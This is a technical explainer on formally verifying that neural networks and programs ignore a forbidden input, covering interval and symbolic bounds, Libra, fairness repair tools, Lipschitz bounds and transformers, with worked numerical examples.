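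AI has already reduced the work of building verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built a tool called vibecheck in two months, using Claude to write the code. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, solving 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded wrong answers.

Claude's approach may save the most work in the software around the network, where slicers often skip difficult language features. Its proofs were about compiled machine code, in which those features have become ordinary instructions. They showed that the code does not crash, which is a property of single runs. Self-composition turns non-interference into a property of single runs too, so the same approach could, in principle, prove that the surrounding software does not let age affect the numbers it passes to the network.

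## Proving an input unused by analysing ranges of values

A complete solver can run out of time because it may have to check an enormous number of on/off patterns of neurons. A faster method runs the network on whole ranges of inputs and computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of sets of values so that the result covers every real run. The method can raise false alarms because the computed range may also contain outputs that never occur.

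Urban (2025), in *Static Analyses for the Properties, Programs, and People of Tomorrow*, illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €27.95 and €4.85, a total of €78.60. Rounding each price up to the next ten euros gives €90. A shopper with €100 can be sure from the rounded total that they have enough. A shopper with €80 also has enough, but the rounded total raises a false alarm.

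### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest version, interval analysis, computes a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value. For a sum, it adds the lowest possible value of each term to get the lower limit and the highest possible value of each term to get the upper limit. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. Suppose both inputs of Network A lie between 0.1 and 1.

| Unit | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Formula after the ReLU |
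|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + s) | 0.2 to 2 | 0.2 to 2 | a + s |
| ReLU(−a − s) | −2 to −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(s) | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | s |
| ReLU(−s) | −1 to −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is the first unit minus the second, minus the third, plus the fourth, so interval analysis gives it a lower limit of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 and an upper limit of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. The real output is a, which lies between 0.1 and 1. To reach −0.8, s would have to be 0.1 in the first unit and 1 in the third. Interval analysis allows this because it doesn't track that both units use the same s.

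Linear bounds, also called symbolic bounds, avoid this by keeping the formulas in the last column. The output is then (a + s) − s = a. Because s cancels, one pass proves that s is unused for all inputs between 0.1 and 1.

*Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) gives an example in which the same weakness affects a decision. Intervals put the scores of two classes at 0 to 10 and −4 to 4. These ranges overlap, so either class might win. With formulas, the ranges shrink to 2 to 8 and −1 to 1, so the first class always wins.

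### When a ReLU may be on or off

If s can range from −1 to 1 while a stays between 0.1 and 1, any of the four ReLUs in Network A may be on or off. The output interval widens to between −1.9 and 3. Linear bounds also work less well, because no single linear formula describes a ReLU that can switch.

There are two common ways to continue. The symbolic method in Urban's lectures gives the output of such a ReLU a new name and remembers only its range. For Network A this again gives −1.9 to 3. A method called DeepPoly encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

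u(z − l)/(u − l),

and the lower line is either 0 or z, whichever fits more closely. For Network A this gives −1.8 to 2, which is tighter but still far from a proof. Neither method is always better, and Urban gives an example in which each succeeds where the other raises a false alarm. Some tools therefore run both and keep the tighter limit at every unit.

Splitting the domain by the signs of s and a + s restores the proof. Each ReLU is then fixed on or off, and the formulas simplify to a, as in the solver's case-by-case check. However, this split needs a cut along the diagonal line a + s = 0. A tool that can only cut the ranges of a and s separately, producing boxes, will never finish, because some box always contains part of that line. If the boxes have width w and one of the cuts is at s = 0, bounding each ReLU between its two lines proves that the output is within 2w of a. Shrinking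 the boxes can therefore prove that s has very little effect on the output, but never that it has none.

Splitting can even make DeepPoly's bounds worse. In one of Urban's examples, DeepPoly computes an upper bound of 0.75 on the losing class's score when the first input ranges from −1 to 1. Restricting that input to the range from 0 to 1 raises the bound to about 1.08, so a proof that had succeeded now fails with a false alarm. The bound rises because DeepPoly chooses a different lower line for two of the ReLUs on the smaller range.

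An analysis can also enclose several ReLUs together. The equation ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z holds at every point, so the tightest joint enclosure of the two ReLUs preserves it. Network A's output then simplifies to a, with no splitting. Finding such enclosures takes more work, so tools usually apply them to small groups of units.

### From scores to decisions

Weights in trained networks rarely cancel exactly, so practical tools usually try to prove that a forbidden input never changes the decision. Suppose Network A triggers an alarm when its output is above 0.5, and both inputs again lie between 0.1 and 1. We can divide the possible inputs into strips, each covering a narrow range of a and the whole range of s. If the computed output stays on one side of 0.5 throughout a strip, s cannot affect the alarm there.

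Interval analysis cannot show that a strip contains only one decision, however narrow the strip, because s alone widens the computed output by 0.9 in each direction. Linear bounds can show this for every strip except the one around a = 0.5, where both decisions occur. In that strip, a alone still determines the decision, but to prove this, an analysis has to work backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it.

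### How Libra works

Libra, the tool that Urban and colleagues built in 2019, combines a fast forward pass with a slow backward pass. Its definition of an unused input comes from input data usage analysis for ordinary programs. The user sets two limits. U is the largest number of undecided ReLUs a region can have and still be analysed by the backward pass, and L is the smallest width to which Libra may cut an input's range. In the credit example, where amount and age both run from 0 to 1 and age is the forbidden input, U is 2 and L is 0.25.

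In the forward pass, Libra starts with the whole domain and computes bounds for each unit. If only one decision is possible in a region, age can't change it, and Libra is done with that region. If at most U ReLUs are undecided, the region goes on to the backward pass. Otherwise Libra cuts the region in half along a permitted input and analyses each half the same way, until the regions reach size L.

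Libra never cuts the range of ages, so two applicants who differ only in age are always in the same region. If it cut the domain at age 0.5, a network that refused everybody older than that would wrongly pass, because each half would contain only one decision. Keeping such applicants together also lets separate processors check the regions independently.

Many regions have the same ReLUs fixed on or off. For requests up to 0.5, three of the four ReLUs are always on. For requests between 0.5 and 0.75, only two of those three are certain to be on. Libra groups these regions under the less specific pattern, so one backward run covers both.

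For each decision, Libra's backward pass starts from the condition that the decision's score is the highest. It then works back through the layers, replacing each unit with the weighted sum that produced it. If the activation pattern fixes a ReLU as active or inactive, Libra follows only that branch. Otherwise, it follows both. This produces polyhedra, regions bounded by linear inequalities, that together contain the inputs leading to that decision.

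Finally, Libra discards age from these regions and keeps only the amounts, a step called projection. If some amount appears under both "approve" and "refuse", two applicants asking for that amount can get different answers because of their ages. Otherwise, age is unused.

This method can detect a rare influence, as in Network B. Suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1 and an output above 0.5 triggers an alarm. Without an alarm, a is at most 0.5, but with one, a can take any value because s = 1 adds 1 to the output. Once s is discarded, the two sets of values for a overlap from 0 to 0.5, so Libra would report that s can change the decision for half the range of a.

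In the credit example, Libra reaches these results:

| Amount requested | Undecided ReLUs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | age never changes the decision |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | age can change the decision above 0.54 |
| 0.75 to 1 | more than 2 | not analysed |

Age can therefore change the decision in 21 per cent of the input space. Libra proves age unused in another 54 per cent and leaves the remaining 25 per cent unanalysed.

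The unanalysed part may also contain bias. Urban's lectures give the network's weights to two decimal places, so we can calculate its scores for a request of 0.9. An applicant of age 0 is approved, with a score of 0.90 for approval and 0.73 for refusal. An applicant of age 1 is refused, with scores of −0.21 and 0.49, so age changes the decision there too.

For ReLU networks, the backward pass is exact in the regions it analyses because it keeps a separate polyhedron for each branch, which can mean following up to 2ᵁ paths for each decision. Libra's percentages can still be too high, because Libra measures a box around each biased region. The proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, so certifying the network as a computer runs it would require bounds that allow for rounding.

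### What Libra found in trained networks

To test whether Libra could detect deliberate bias, Urban and colleagues trained networks on German credit records. They first made the data fair with respect to age by copying one age group's records for every other age group, so that each person had a counterpart in every other group with the same credit rating. For the biased version, they gave bad ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 or over who had asked for more than €1,000, until 20 per cent of the records had a counterpart that differed only in age and rating.

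They trained eight small networks on each version. For loans over €1,000, age could change the decision in a median of 6.72 per cent of the whole input space after training on fair data and 23.41 per cent after training on biased data. For smaller loans, the medians were 0.19 and 0.45 per cent, partly because those loans make up only 4 per cent of the space.

The 6.72 per cent is as interesting as the increase because every network learned to use age somewhere, even though age had no relation to the rating anywhere in the fair data. The training records are a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and training does little to determine how a network behaves away from those records. Fair training data therefore cannot replace a check on the network itself.

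Libra can also check whether an input affects results within a particular group. Using data about the risk of reoffending, the team checked whether race could change the assessment of people under 25. The median share of the input space where it could rose from about 0.3 per cent to 1 per cent after the team planted racial bias in the data. For white defendants, the number of earlier offences could change the assessment in 18 to 25 per cent of the space. That influence is intended, but Libra cannot distinguish intended influences from unwanted ones.

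The networks in these tests had only 20 hidden units. To see how the method scales, the team trained larger ones on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the forbidden input. The table shows how much of the full input space Libra could settle within 13 hours, depending on how the forward pass computed its bounds.

| Hidden units | Intervals | DeepPoly | Symbolic | Time with symbolic |
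|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 h 29 min |
| 80 | 0.05% | 43.7% | 61.4% | 10 h 25 min |
| 320 | 0% | 0.02% | 24.3% | 9 h 42 min |

At 1,280 hidden units, even an analysis of half the space ran for more than 13 hours. The 24.3 per cent result at 320 units is weaker than it looks, because the forward pass settled all of it, in regions where the network gives everybody the same answer. Libra found no region where both answers occurred and few enough ReLUs were undecided for the backward pass.

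More precise bounds take more computation per region but can save time overall, because the forward pass settles more regions and leaves fewer for the slow backward pass. On a Japanese credit dataset with the tightest limits, Libra settled 15 per cent of the space with intervals, 58 per cent with symbolic bounds and 70 per cent with DeepPoly.

The size of the domain matters more than the size of the network. For white private-sector workers aged up to 53.5, who make up about 1 per cent of the census space, Libra settled 98.7 per cent of the domain in three and a half hours, even for a network with 1,280 hidden units. For a group covering 0.009 per cent of the space, it settled 99.9 per cent in seven minutes. An auditor interested in one group can therefore get a proof for a network that is far too large to certify for everyone.

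These measurements date from 2019. Better bounds and splitting rules have since made the method faster on small networks, but in September 2025 Urban still used the figures for 80, 320 and 1,280 units to illustrate its limits.

Some classifiers can't be certified because they do depend on the forbidden input. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) describes results from a later verifier, Fairify, whose developers ran it on 25 classifiers that researchers commonly use to test fairness tools. It proved 19 unfair, left six undecided and certified none. On one census classifier, it spent almost three hours on 21 of 16,000 regions, finding violations in 15 and reaching no answer in the other six. A faster tool might settle the six undecided classifiers, but no correct tool could certify the 19 unfair ones.

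### A runway warning that should ignore altitude

Urban's defence for the habilitation, a senior French academic qualification, includes an example from a collaboration with Airbus. A small neural network warns pilots when an aircraft may run off the end of a runway. It is a surrogate, which means it reproduces the results of a slower calculation with less computing power. Its inputs are the aircraft's weight, the temperature, the altitude, the speed, the wind and the slope of the runway. It has four hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and its output is either to land or to go around for another attempt.

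The requirement is that, within a certain range, changing only the altitude at which the system assesses the risk should not change the warning. Altitude is therefore the forbidden input, although the network reads it.

All six inputs run from −1 to 1 after scaling. Halving the range of each permitted input once gives 32 boxes, each covering the full range of altitudes. Interval analysis settled 46.9 per cent of the space (equivalent to 15 boxes), and combining several kinds of bounds settled 90.6 per cent (equivalent to 29). With one more halving allowed, the combination settled the whole space in about two seconds. Interval analysis reached 84.4 per cent in 65 seconds. A better rule for choosing which input to split next, published in 2022, cut the combination's time to 1.6 seconds.

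These figures show only how much of the space the analysis could decide. The slides don't report whether the network passed, but they print all the network's weights, so we can test it ourselves. Its last layer compares an estimated distance with 1,864, which is presumably the length of the runway. When the aircraft's weight, the temperature, the speed and the wind are at the top of their ranges and the slope is at the bottom, the estimate at the lowest altitude is about 1,656, so the aircraft can land. At the highest altitude, it is 1,864.15, so the aircraft must go around.

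Altitude can therefore change the warning, so the network fails the check over the full range. With the other inputs at these values, the warning changes only when the scaled altitude is above 0.998. This violation would disappear if the permitted range stopped at 0.99, so the certificate should state the exact range.

Another of Urban's slides leads to the same conclusion. According to the slide, fixing the altitude at its lowest value guarantees the network's answer, whatever the other five inputs are. Fixing nothing doesn't guarantee it, so some combination of inputs must produce the other answer, and lowering only the altitude to its lowest value would change the answer back. With intervals, which give less precise bounds, the explanation was longer because the analysis also had to fix the speed and the slope to prove the answer.

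### Training a network to pass

Any network passes if the forbidden input s is replaced with a constant or left out. Conversely, if a network passes the exact test over its whole domain, replacing s with a constant would not change any of its answers.

Special training is therefore most useful where a constant would reduce accuracy too much, or where the input should matter for some people. Urban and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to treat all ages alike for loans below a threshold but to be more cautious with larger ones.

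Zhang and Sun try to guarantee the exact condition through training. They start with random weights close to zero and use Fairify to prove that the untrained network ignores the forbidden input. This worked for all six of their datasets and took between 2 and 38 minutes. During training, they randomise the forbidden input. If it has k possible values, each record keeps its true value with probability

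e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1),

and otherwise gets one of the other values at random. When γ is zero, all values are equally likely, so the forbidden input carries no information about the right answer.

In experiments on nine combinations of dataset and forbidden input, changing the forbidden input did not change the decision for any test record. With ordinary training, the share of unaffected records ranged from 26 per cent, for gender in data on law students, to 97 per cent. Randomising the input reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average and made training about 2 per cent slower.

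The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. Under its main theorem, the network is only "expected to be" fair after an update, because the unwanted weight changes average out to zero. In a real update, these changes usually don't cancel exactly.

A network might output θs, where s is −1 or 1, and make its decision by the sign of the output. If training starts at θ = 0, s has no effect at first. With s randomised and two possible labels, each record in the first batch is equally likely to raise or lower θ, always by the same amount. Zhang and Sun train on batches of 64 records, and 64 such changes cancel exactly only about 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, θ is nonzero after the first update and s completely determines the decision.

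In a realistic network, the permitted inputs would usually outweigh such a small dependence, so it would affect only people close to the boundary between two decisions. Tests on a few thousand records could easily miss those people. Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the untrained networks, so their results for the trained ones are strong experimental evidence rather than certificates. Running a verifier on the trained networks would show whether they have such a dependence, wherever the verifier could finish.

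### Repairing a network around chosen inputs

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a narrower guarantee. Its tool, ProF, takes a trained network and 100 records. It changes the network's weights until it can prove that, for each record, everyone with the same permitted inputs gets the same decision, whatever their value for the forbidden input.

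ProF does this in two steps. It first computes intervals for the values entering the last layer and uses ordinary training to narrow them, which reduces the effect of the forbidden input but does not prove that the decision ignores it. It then uses an optimiser to find the smallest change to the last layer that makes the decision provably constant around each of the 100 records.

The second step depends heavily on the bounds. In an example of theirs, the forbidden input x₁ ranges from 0 to 8 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The hidden units are

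h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

and the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. The decision is positive if the score is at least zero. Each hidden unit can reach 14, so intervals allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 28. The real maximum is 16, because x₂ cannot be high for one unit and low for the other. To keep the score from going negative, a repair based on intervals has to shrink both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036. Linear bounds limit the sum to 19.6, so 0.051 is small enough. ProF uses linear bounds in this step because they let it keep more of the original network.

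The table gives the share of inputs for which changing the forbidden attribute could change the decision, averaged over nine combinations of dataset and attribute.

| Inputs checked | Before repair | After the best earlier method | After ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 records used for repair | 9.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| The whole dataset | 10.6% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.8% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

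Only the zero in the first row is proven. The other improvements show that the repair carries over well to new people, but they were measured by enumerating or sampling values around a finite set of inputs. ProF took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not compare it with replacing the forbidden input by a constant. That would have given zero in all three rows, but how much accuracy it would have lost is unknown.

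ProF can also enforce a condition that a constant would not satisfy. In one test, two people counted as similar if their working hours differed by at most one hour a week, whatever their gender. ProF again reached zero on the 100 chosen records. But no useful network could meet this condition for everybody. Someone working 40 hours would have to get the same decision as someone working 41, who would have to match someone working 42, and so on, so the network would have to ignore working hours. A condition of this kind therefore makes sense only around selected people.

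After the repair, decisions outside the proved regions can still depend on the forbidden attribute. Ma and colleagues ran four tools that search for people whose decision changes with that attribute. On average, the tools found between 5 and 16 per cent as many cases as before the repair, but for race in the census data, one tool still found 74 per cent as many.

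## Bounding how much a forbidden input can change the output

A slicer can only keep an input or leave it out, and it keeps nearly every input of a trained network. It is therefore more useful to bound how much a forbidden input can change the output. If an applicant's age can change a credit score by at most 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 100, few people would worry about its influence, and the score satisfies approximate non-interference with a tolerance of 0.001.

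Checking exactly whether the output change stays within a tolerance is co-NP-complete, so faster methods compute an upper bound on the change. The bound is sound if the real change never exceeds it, and precise if it is not much higher than the real change.

### The steepest slope

Write N(p, s) for the output when the permitted inputs are p and the forbidden input is s. The Lipschitz constant of N with respect to s is the smallest number L for which

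|N(p, s) − N(p, s′)| ≤ L × |s − s′|

for all p, s and s′ in the domain. It is the fastest rate at which s alone can change the output. If s has a range of width w, changing s moves the output by at most L × w. A constant of zero means exact non-interference.

On a box-shaped domain, L is the largest size of the derivative ∂N/∂s anywhere away from the kinks, because the change in the output is the integral of the derivative between s and s′. A certificate needs a bound on the derivative at all of these points, so the gradient at a single point is not enough.

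In Network B, the derivative is 0 when s is below 0.9 and 10 when s is above it. If s ranges from 0 to 1, L is 10, so the bound on the change is also 10. The actual change is 1, because the derivative is 10 only over the last tenth of the range. If s ranges from 0 to 0.8, the derivative is 0 throughout, so the bound is 0, which proves that s is unused.

Cutting the range of s at the kink makes the first bound exact. The output changes by at most 0 × 0.9 below the kink and 10 × 0.1 above it, for a total of at most 1. Libra must never cut the range of the forbidden input, but cutting is safe here because when s moves across several pieces, the output changes by at most the sum of their bounds.

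Network A is harder to bound. Suppose a lies between 0.1 and 1 and s between −1 and 1, so that every ReLU may be on or off.

| Term | Derivative with respect to s, if the ReLU is on | Possible derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + s) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −ReLU(−a − s) | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| −ReLU(s) | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(−s) | −1 | −1 to 0 |

Adding the ranges gives a derivative between −2 and 2, although the true derivative is 0. Away from the kinks, exactly one of the first two ReLUs and exactly one of the last two are on, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this. Since s has a range of width 2, the bound on the change is 4. Splitting the range at s = 0 lowers the bound to 1, because the derivatives cancel exactly when s is positive.

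### Multiplying the layers

The easiest bound to compute for a deep network is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the whole network's constant is at most this product. For a layer of weights, the constant is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen any vector. A ReLU never increases a distance, so its constant is 1. Ten weight layers with a norm of 3 therefore give a bound of 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

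The product is usually far too high because it is exact only when every layer stretches the same change as much as it can. Suppose a network has two units per layer. Its odd layers multiply the first value by 3 and the second by 0.1, and its even layers multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. Every layer has a norm of 3, but each pair of layers multiplies both values by 0.3. After ten layers, a change has shrunk to at most 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, of its original size.

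For a single forbidden input s, we can replace the norm of the first layer with the Euclidean norm of the vector of weights attached to s. If these weights are all zero, the bound is zero, which proves, as a structural slice would, that s cannot affect the output. If s has just one non-zero weight, 0.000001, the slice has to keep s. But with nine more layers of norm 3, the bound is 0.000001 × 3⁹, so s can change the output by no more than about 0.02 per unit change in s.

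Training can keep the norms small. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two small image classifiers that were both right about 45 per cent of the time. The product of the norms was 7,618.8 with ordinary training and 15.2 with limits on the weights.

Much of the work that Brau and colleagues describe goes further and keeps every layer's constant at or below 1, which makes the whole network "1-Lipschitz". One approach adds a penalty during training, which brings the weights close to the required form but doesn't guarantee the bound. Two other approaches do guarantee it. One passes freely chosen parameters through a formula that always produces a suitable matrix, and the other uses an optimiser whose steps never leave the set of suitable matrices.

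A designer could use a network with 1-Lipschitz layers to limit the influence of a forbidden input s. If s ranges from 0 to 1 and the designer multiplies it by 0.01 before the first layer, s can change each score by at most 0.01. Retraining cannot break this guarantee as long as it keeps the layers 1-Lipschitz. In an ordinary network, training could cancel the scaling by making the weights on s a hundred times larger.

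### Derivatives at the kinks

Bounds on a derivative also have to cover the points where a ReLU has no derivative. *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) handles these points with a generalised derivative, which is a set of slopes instead of a single number. At a kink, the set contains the slopes the function approaches from nearby points and every value between them. For a ReLU at zero, the set is the interval from 0 to 1.

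Their analysis computes two ranges for every quantity in the network, one for its value and one for its derivative with respect to the chosen input. That input starts with a derivative of 1, and all the others start with 0. If the values entering a ReLU are all positive, the derivative passes through unchanged. If they are all negative, it becomes 0. If they include zero, the new range has to contain both 0 and the old derivative. For Network B, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the steps are:

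| Quantity | Values | Derivative with respect to s |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| s − 0.9 | −0.9 to 0.1 | 1 |
| h = ReLU(s − 0.9) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10h | 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 |
| a + 10h | 0 to 2 | 0 to 10 |

One forward pass covers one input, which suits a question about one forbidden input. The result is also sound at the kinks. For ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) at s = 0, common software returns a gradient of 0, while this analysis gives a range from 0 to 2, which is imprecise but contains the true gradient of 1.

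Laurel and colleagues analyze a two-pixel image whose contrast varies with a parameter α between 0 and 0.1. Each adjusted pixel goes through min and max functions, which have kinks like a ReLU's, and then through a small network. For the more sensitive of the two outputs, their analysis bounds the derivative with respect to α between −0.84 and 0.012, so the output can change by at most 0.084. The same analysis bounds the output's value between 0.09 and 0.24, which alone would allow a change of 0.15. The actual change is about 0.04.

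The DeepJ tool handled a convolutional network with over 62,000 neurons. The median analysis time was 15 seconds for haze or contrast and under 1.4 minutes for rotation. Its bounds were up to several orders of magnitude tighter than those obtained by multiplying the network's global Lipschitz constant by the Lipschitz constant of the image change. DeepJ can also account for rounding errors, but this makes it about three to four times slower. However, each test started from one fixed image and varied only the strength of the haze, contrast or rotation. A certificate for a forbidden input must also let the permitted inputs vary, which leaves more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive and widens the derivative ranges.

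Later versions have made the bounds much tighter. *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation* (Laurel, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces intervals with zonotopes, shapes that record when two quantities depend on the same source. This made bounds on a network's Lipschitz constant up to 11,850 times more precise. *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation* (Laurel, Qian and colleagues, 2023) reports a further improvement of up to 2,750 times on its largest convolutional network. These are the best cases, but they show how much of an interval bound can come from the method rather than the network.

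Derivative bounds are valid only if the output never jumps. For example, a program might set k to 4 when s is above 0.9 and to 3 otherwise, then return k × a. Its derivative with respect to s is zero on both sides of 0.9, but crossing 0.9 changes the result by a. DeepJ accepts branches, but its guarantee requires both branches to give the same value where they meet. Laurel and colleagues show that no algorithm can always check this, so they leave the check to the programmer or to a separate analysis. ReLU networks always meet this condition, but the software that prepares their inputs often doesn't.

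### Measuring the effect on a program's result

For programs with jumps, an analysis can bound the change in the result directly. *Quantitative Input Usage Static Analysis* (Mazzucato, Campion and Urban, 2024) does this with a measure called Range. For each setting of the other inputs, it takes the difference between the highest and lowest results that changing one input can produce. Range is the largest such difference, so it is the smallest tolerance at which the program satisfies approximate non-interference.

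Their example is an alarm that rates the risk of an aircraft's landing from 0 to 3. The angle to the runway can be 1, which is good, or −4, which is bad. The speed can be 1, 2 or 3.

| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At speed 1, changing the angle moves the risk from 3 to 0, so the angle has a Range of 3. With the angle at 1, changing the speed moves the risk between 0 and 2, so the speed has a Range of 2. Counting the different results each input can produce ranks the speed higher instead, because it can produce three and the angle only two. Range is the right measure for approximate non-interference.

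Listing every case is impossible for continuous inputs, so the tool divides the possible results into buckets and works backwards from each one to a region that contains all the inputs leading to it. It then discards the input in question, as Libra does for decisions. If the remaining regions for several buckets overlap, changing that input might move the result from any of those buckets to any other. The bound is the distance from the bottom of the lowest of these buckets to the top of the highest. Wide buckets make the bound less precise. With buckets one unit wide, for example, even an input that has no effect gets a bound of 1.

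The tightness of the bound also depends on the shapes of the regions. When the angle could take any value from −4 to 4, the tool gave a Range of 3 for both inputs, because its regions could not represent the symmetry around an angle of zero. Splitting the domain at zero lowered the bound for speed to 2, which is the true value.

Mazzucato and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the calculation in Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt. The program averages the growth figures for each of four countries, then averages the four results. Norway has only one figure, which therefore counts for a quarter of the answer. If growth can lie anywhere between −20 and 20 per cent, changing Norway's figure can move the answer by up to 40/4 = 10 percentage points, which matches the tool's bound. For each of Portugal's three figures, the tool's bound is 5 points, but the real maximum is 40/12,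 or about 3.3.

But two of the reported bounds are too low. By the same arithmetic, each of the United Kingdom's four figures can move the answer by 2.5 points and each of the three American figures by 3.3, but the published table gives 2 and 3. Either the analysed program differs from the printed one, or the prototype has an error. The method's proof of soundness doesn't cover mistakes in its implementation, and a user who relied on these two numbers as tolerances would underestimate how far an input can move the answer.

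### Abstract Lipschitz Continuity

Sometimes the size of a change in the raw input is not what matters. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, compare chosen properties of the inputs with chosen properties of the outputs. A program f satisfies their condition with constant k if, for all inputs x and y,

distance between the output properties of f(x) and f(y) ≤ k × distance between the input properties of x and y.

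One of their examples is a malware detector that counts how often a suspicious byte appears in a file. The input property is the file's contents regardless of byte order, and distance is the number of single-byte edits. The output property is the block of ten containing the count, such as 0–9 or 10–19. One edit can raise the count from 9 to 10, which moves the top of the block from 9 to 19, so k is 10. Reordering the bytes counts as no change, so it must leave the block the same.

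The condition implies exact non-interference if the input property is everything except s and only equal outputs are at distance zero. Two inputs that differ only in s are then at distance zero, and k × 0 is zero for every k, so their outputs must be equal. This requirement is too strict for most trained networks.

The same paper defines a weaker condition, partial abstract non-interference, which allows outputs to differ by up to ε when the input properties are at distance zero. If the input property is the same as before and the output property is the output itself, this is approximate non-interference. Campion and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the distances, any program with a constant k for some other input property satisfies it. The tolerance ε is then 2kε′, where ε′ measures how far an input can be from the set of all inputs that the policy treats as identical to it.

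If s in Network B ranges from 0 to 1 and distance is the ordinary difference in s, then k is 10 and ε′ is 1. The theorem therefore gives a tolerance of 20, twice the direct bound of 10. The proof doubles the bound because it compares each input with the whole set instead of comparing the two inputs with each other.

A different distance avoids this loss. Campion and colleagues allow infinite distances, and when k is positive, pairs of inputs at infinite distance can have any outputs. If we set the distance to |s − s′| when the permitted inputs agree and to infinity when they don't, k is the Lipschitz constant with respect to s. Their convention for k = 0 also leaves pairs at infinite distance unrestricted, so k = 0 means exact non-interference.

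Ordinary Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds another, but these abstract ones may not. Suppose the first program copies s, a whole number from 0 to 9, and the chosen output property is which block of ten contains the output. That block is always 0–9, so the constant is 0. A second program copies its exact input to its output and has a constant of 1. The product of the constants is 0, yet the combined program copies s, so its output can change by 9.

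The two constants can be combined only if, for some finite t, every distance between the second program's inputs is at most t times the distance between the same values as the first program's outputs. The combined constant is then k₁ × t × k₂. In the example no finite t works, because 0 and 9 lie in the same block. The same mistake could arise when an auditor checks a credit system in stages. A proof that the first stage never reveals an applicant's age band would be useless if the second stage reads something that varies with age inside the band.

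### Transformers

Dot-product attention, the usual kind in transformers, has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this using a position whose vector is zero. Its matching scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every position. But a tiny change in its vector shifts attention between the other positions, and if their values are far apart, the output changes a lot.

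In dot-product attention, no single constant bounds how much the output changes per unit change in one token for all inputs. Suppose there are three tokens, with one-number vectors x, c and −c. Each matching score is the product of two of these numbers, and each token's value is the number itself. At x = 0, the derivative of the first token's output with respect to x is (2c² + 1)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

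Real language models choose tokens from a finite list, so their inputs can't grow without limit. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes this point and uses a finite constant for attention on bounded inputs. According to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), that constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a text 100 times as long has a constant ten times as large. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that replacing the dot product with a squared distance removes the dependence on the size of the inputs but not on their number.

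The practical difficulty is therefore the size of the bound. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while limiting how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They removed the usual normalisation steps and changed the attention and the connections between layers to make a finite bound possible. To compute it, they bounded how large each layer's activations could become, then combined the layers' constants. The table gives results for models with about 145 million parameters.

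| Limits on the weights | Proved constant | Accuracy on new text |
|---|---|---|
| strictest | 10 | 21.2% |
| looser | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| loosest, with four times as much training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| none (the ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |

Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the constant to a number with 265 digits. In that model each weight matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 16, so a feed-forward block with two matrices has a constant of about 227, and the effects of many layers multiply. The true constant is probably much lower. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the activations stayed far from the worst case the bound allows. But this measurement doesn't prove a lower constant, so a sound certificate can't rely on it.

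Even the constant of 10 gives a weak guarantee for a forbidden word. Newhouse and colleagues cap the size of a token's vector, measured as the root mean square of its entries, at 1. Swapping one token for another can therefore move the input by up to 2, and the scores could move by up to 20 without violating the bound. By comparison, GPT-2 small scored "Mary" only 2.57 points above "John" when it chose between the two names.

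A much smaller model, trained on Shakespeare, did better. Its constant was below 2 and its accuracy was 60 per cent. Its prediction error was also lower than a published baseline's, though the baseline may not have been well tuned.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

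### When the bound protects a decision

A Lipschitz constant means little until we compare it with the gap between a classifier's two highest scores. Newhouse and colleagues note that dividing all the scores by L turns any constant L into 1. The decisions stay the same but are no better protected, because the gaps shrink by the same factor.

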